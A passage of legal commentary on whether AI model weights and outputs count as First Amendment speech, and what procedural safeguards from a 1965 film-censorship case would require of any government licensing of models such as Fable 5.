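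Something unreadable can still be protected speech. A compressed copy of a novel is also just a string of numbers, but the First Amendment certainly protects it because anyone can recover the novel. According to another article in Lawfare, language models are "pure speech" because developers make them from human expression to produce more of it, and courts should therefore apply strict scrutiny. The same article notes that this view is contestable and that governments could still regulate AI systems.

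The comparison with the novel is only partly convincing, because a novel has a particular message that its author chose. A model can generate arguments for either side of almost any question, depending on what the user asks. Its developer does choose some things, such as the tone of its answers and which subjects are off limits. A law that dictated those choices would look much more like censorship than a law that required a licence to export a model good at breaking into computers. Users also have a First Amendment claim, because the amendment protects the right to receive information and because they use models to write things that are clearly speech.

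*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court set out such protections in 1965, in a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. A censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly to stop a film, and prove there that the film is unprotected. The June order had no deadline and gave no reasons, and Anthropic's customer had to go to court instead of the government. A licensing law with those three protections would probably have forced officials to explain within days what they thought Fable 5 could do.
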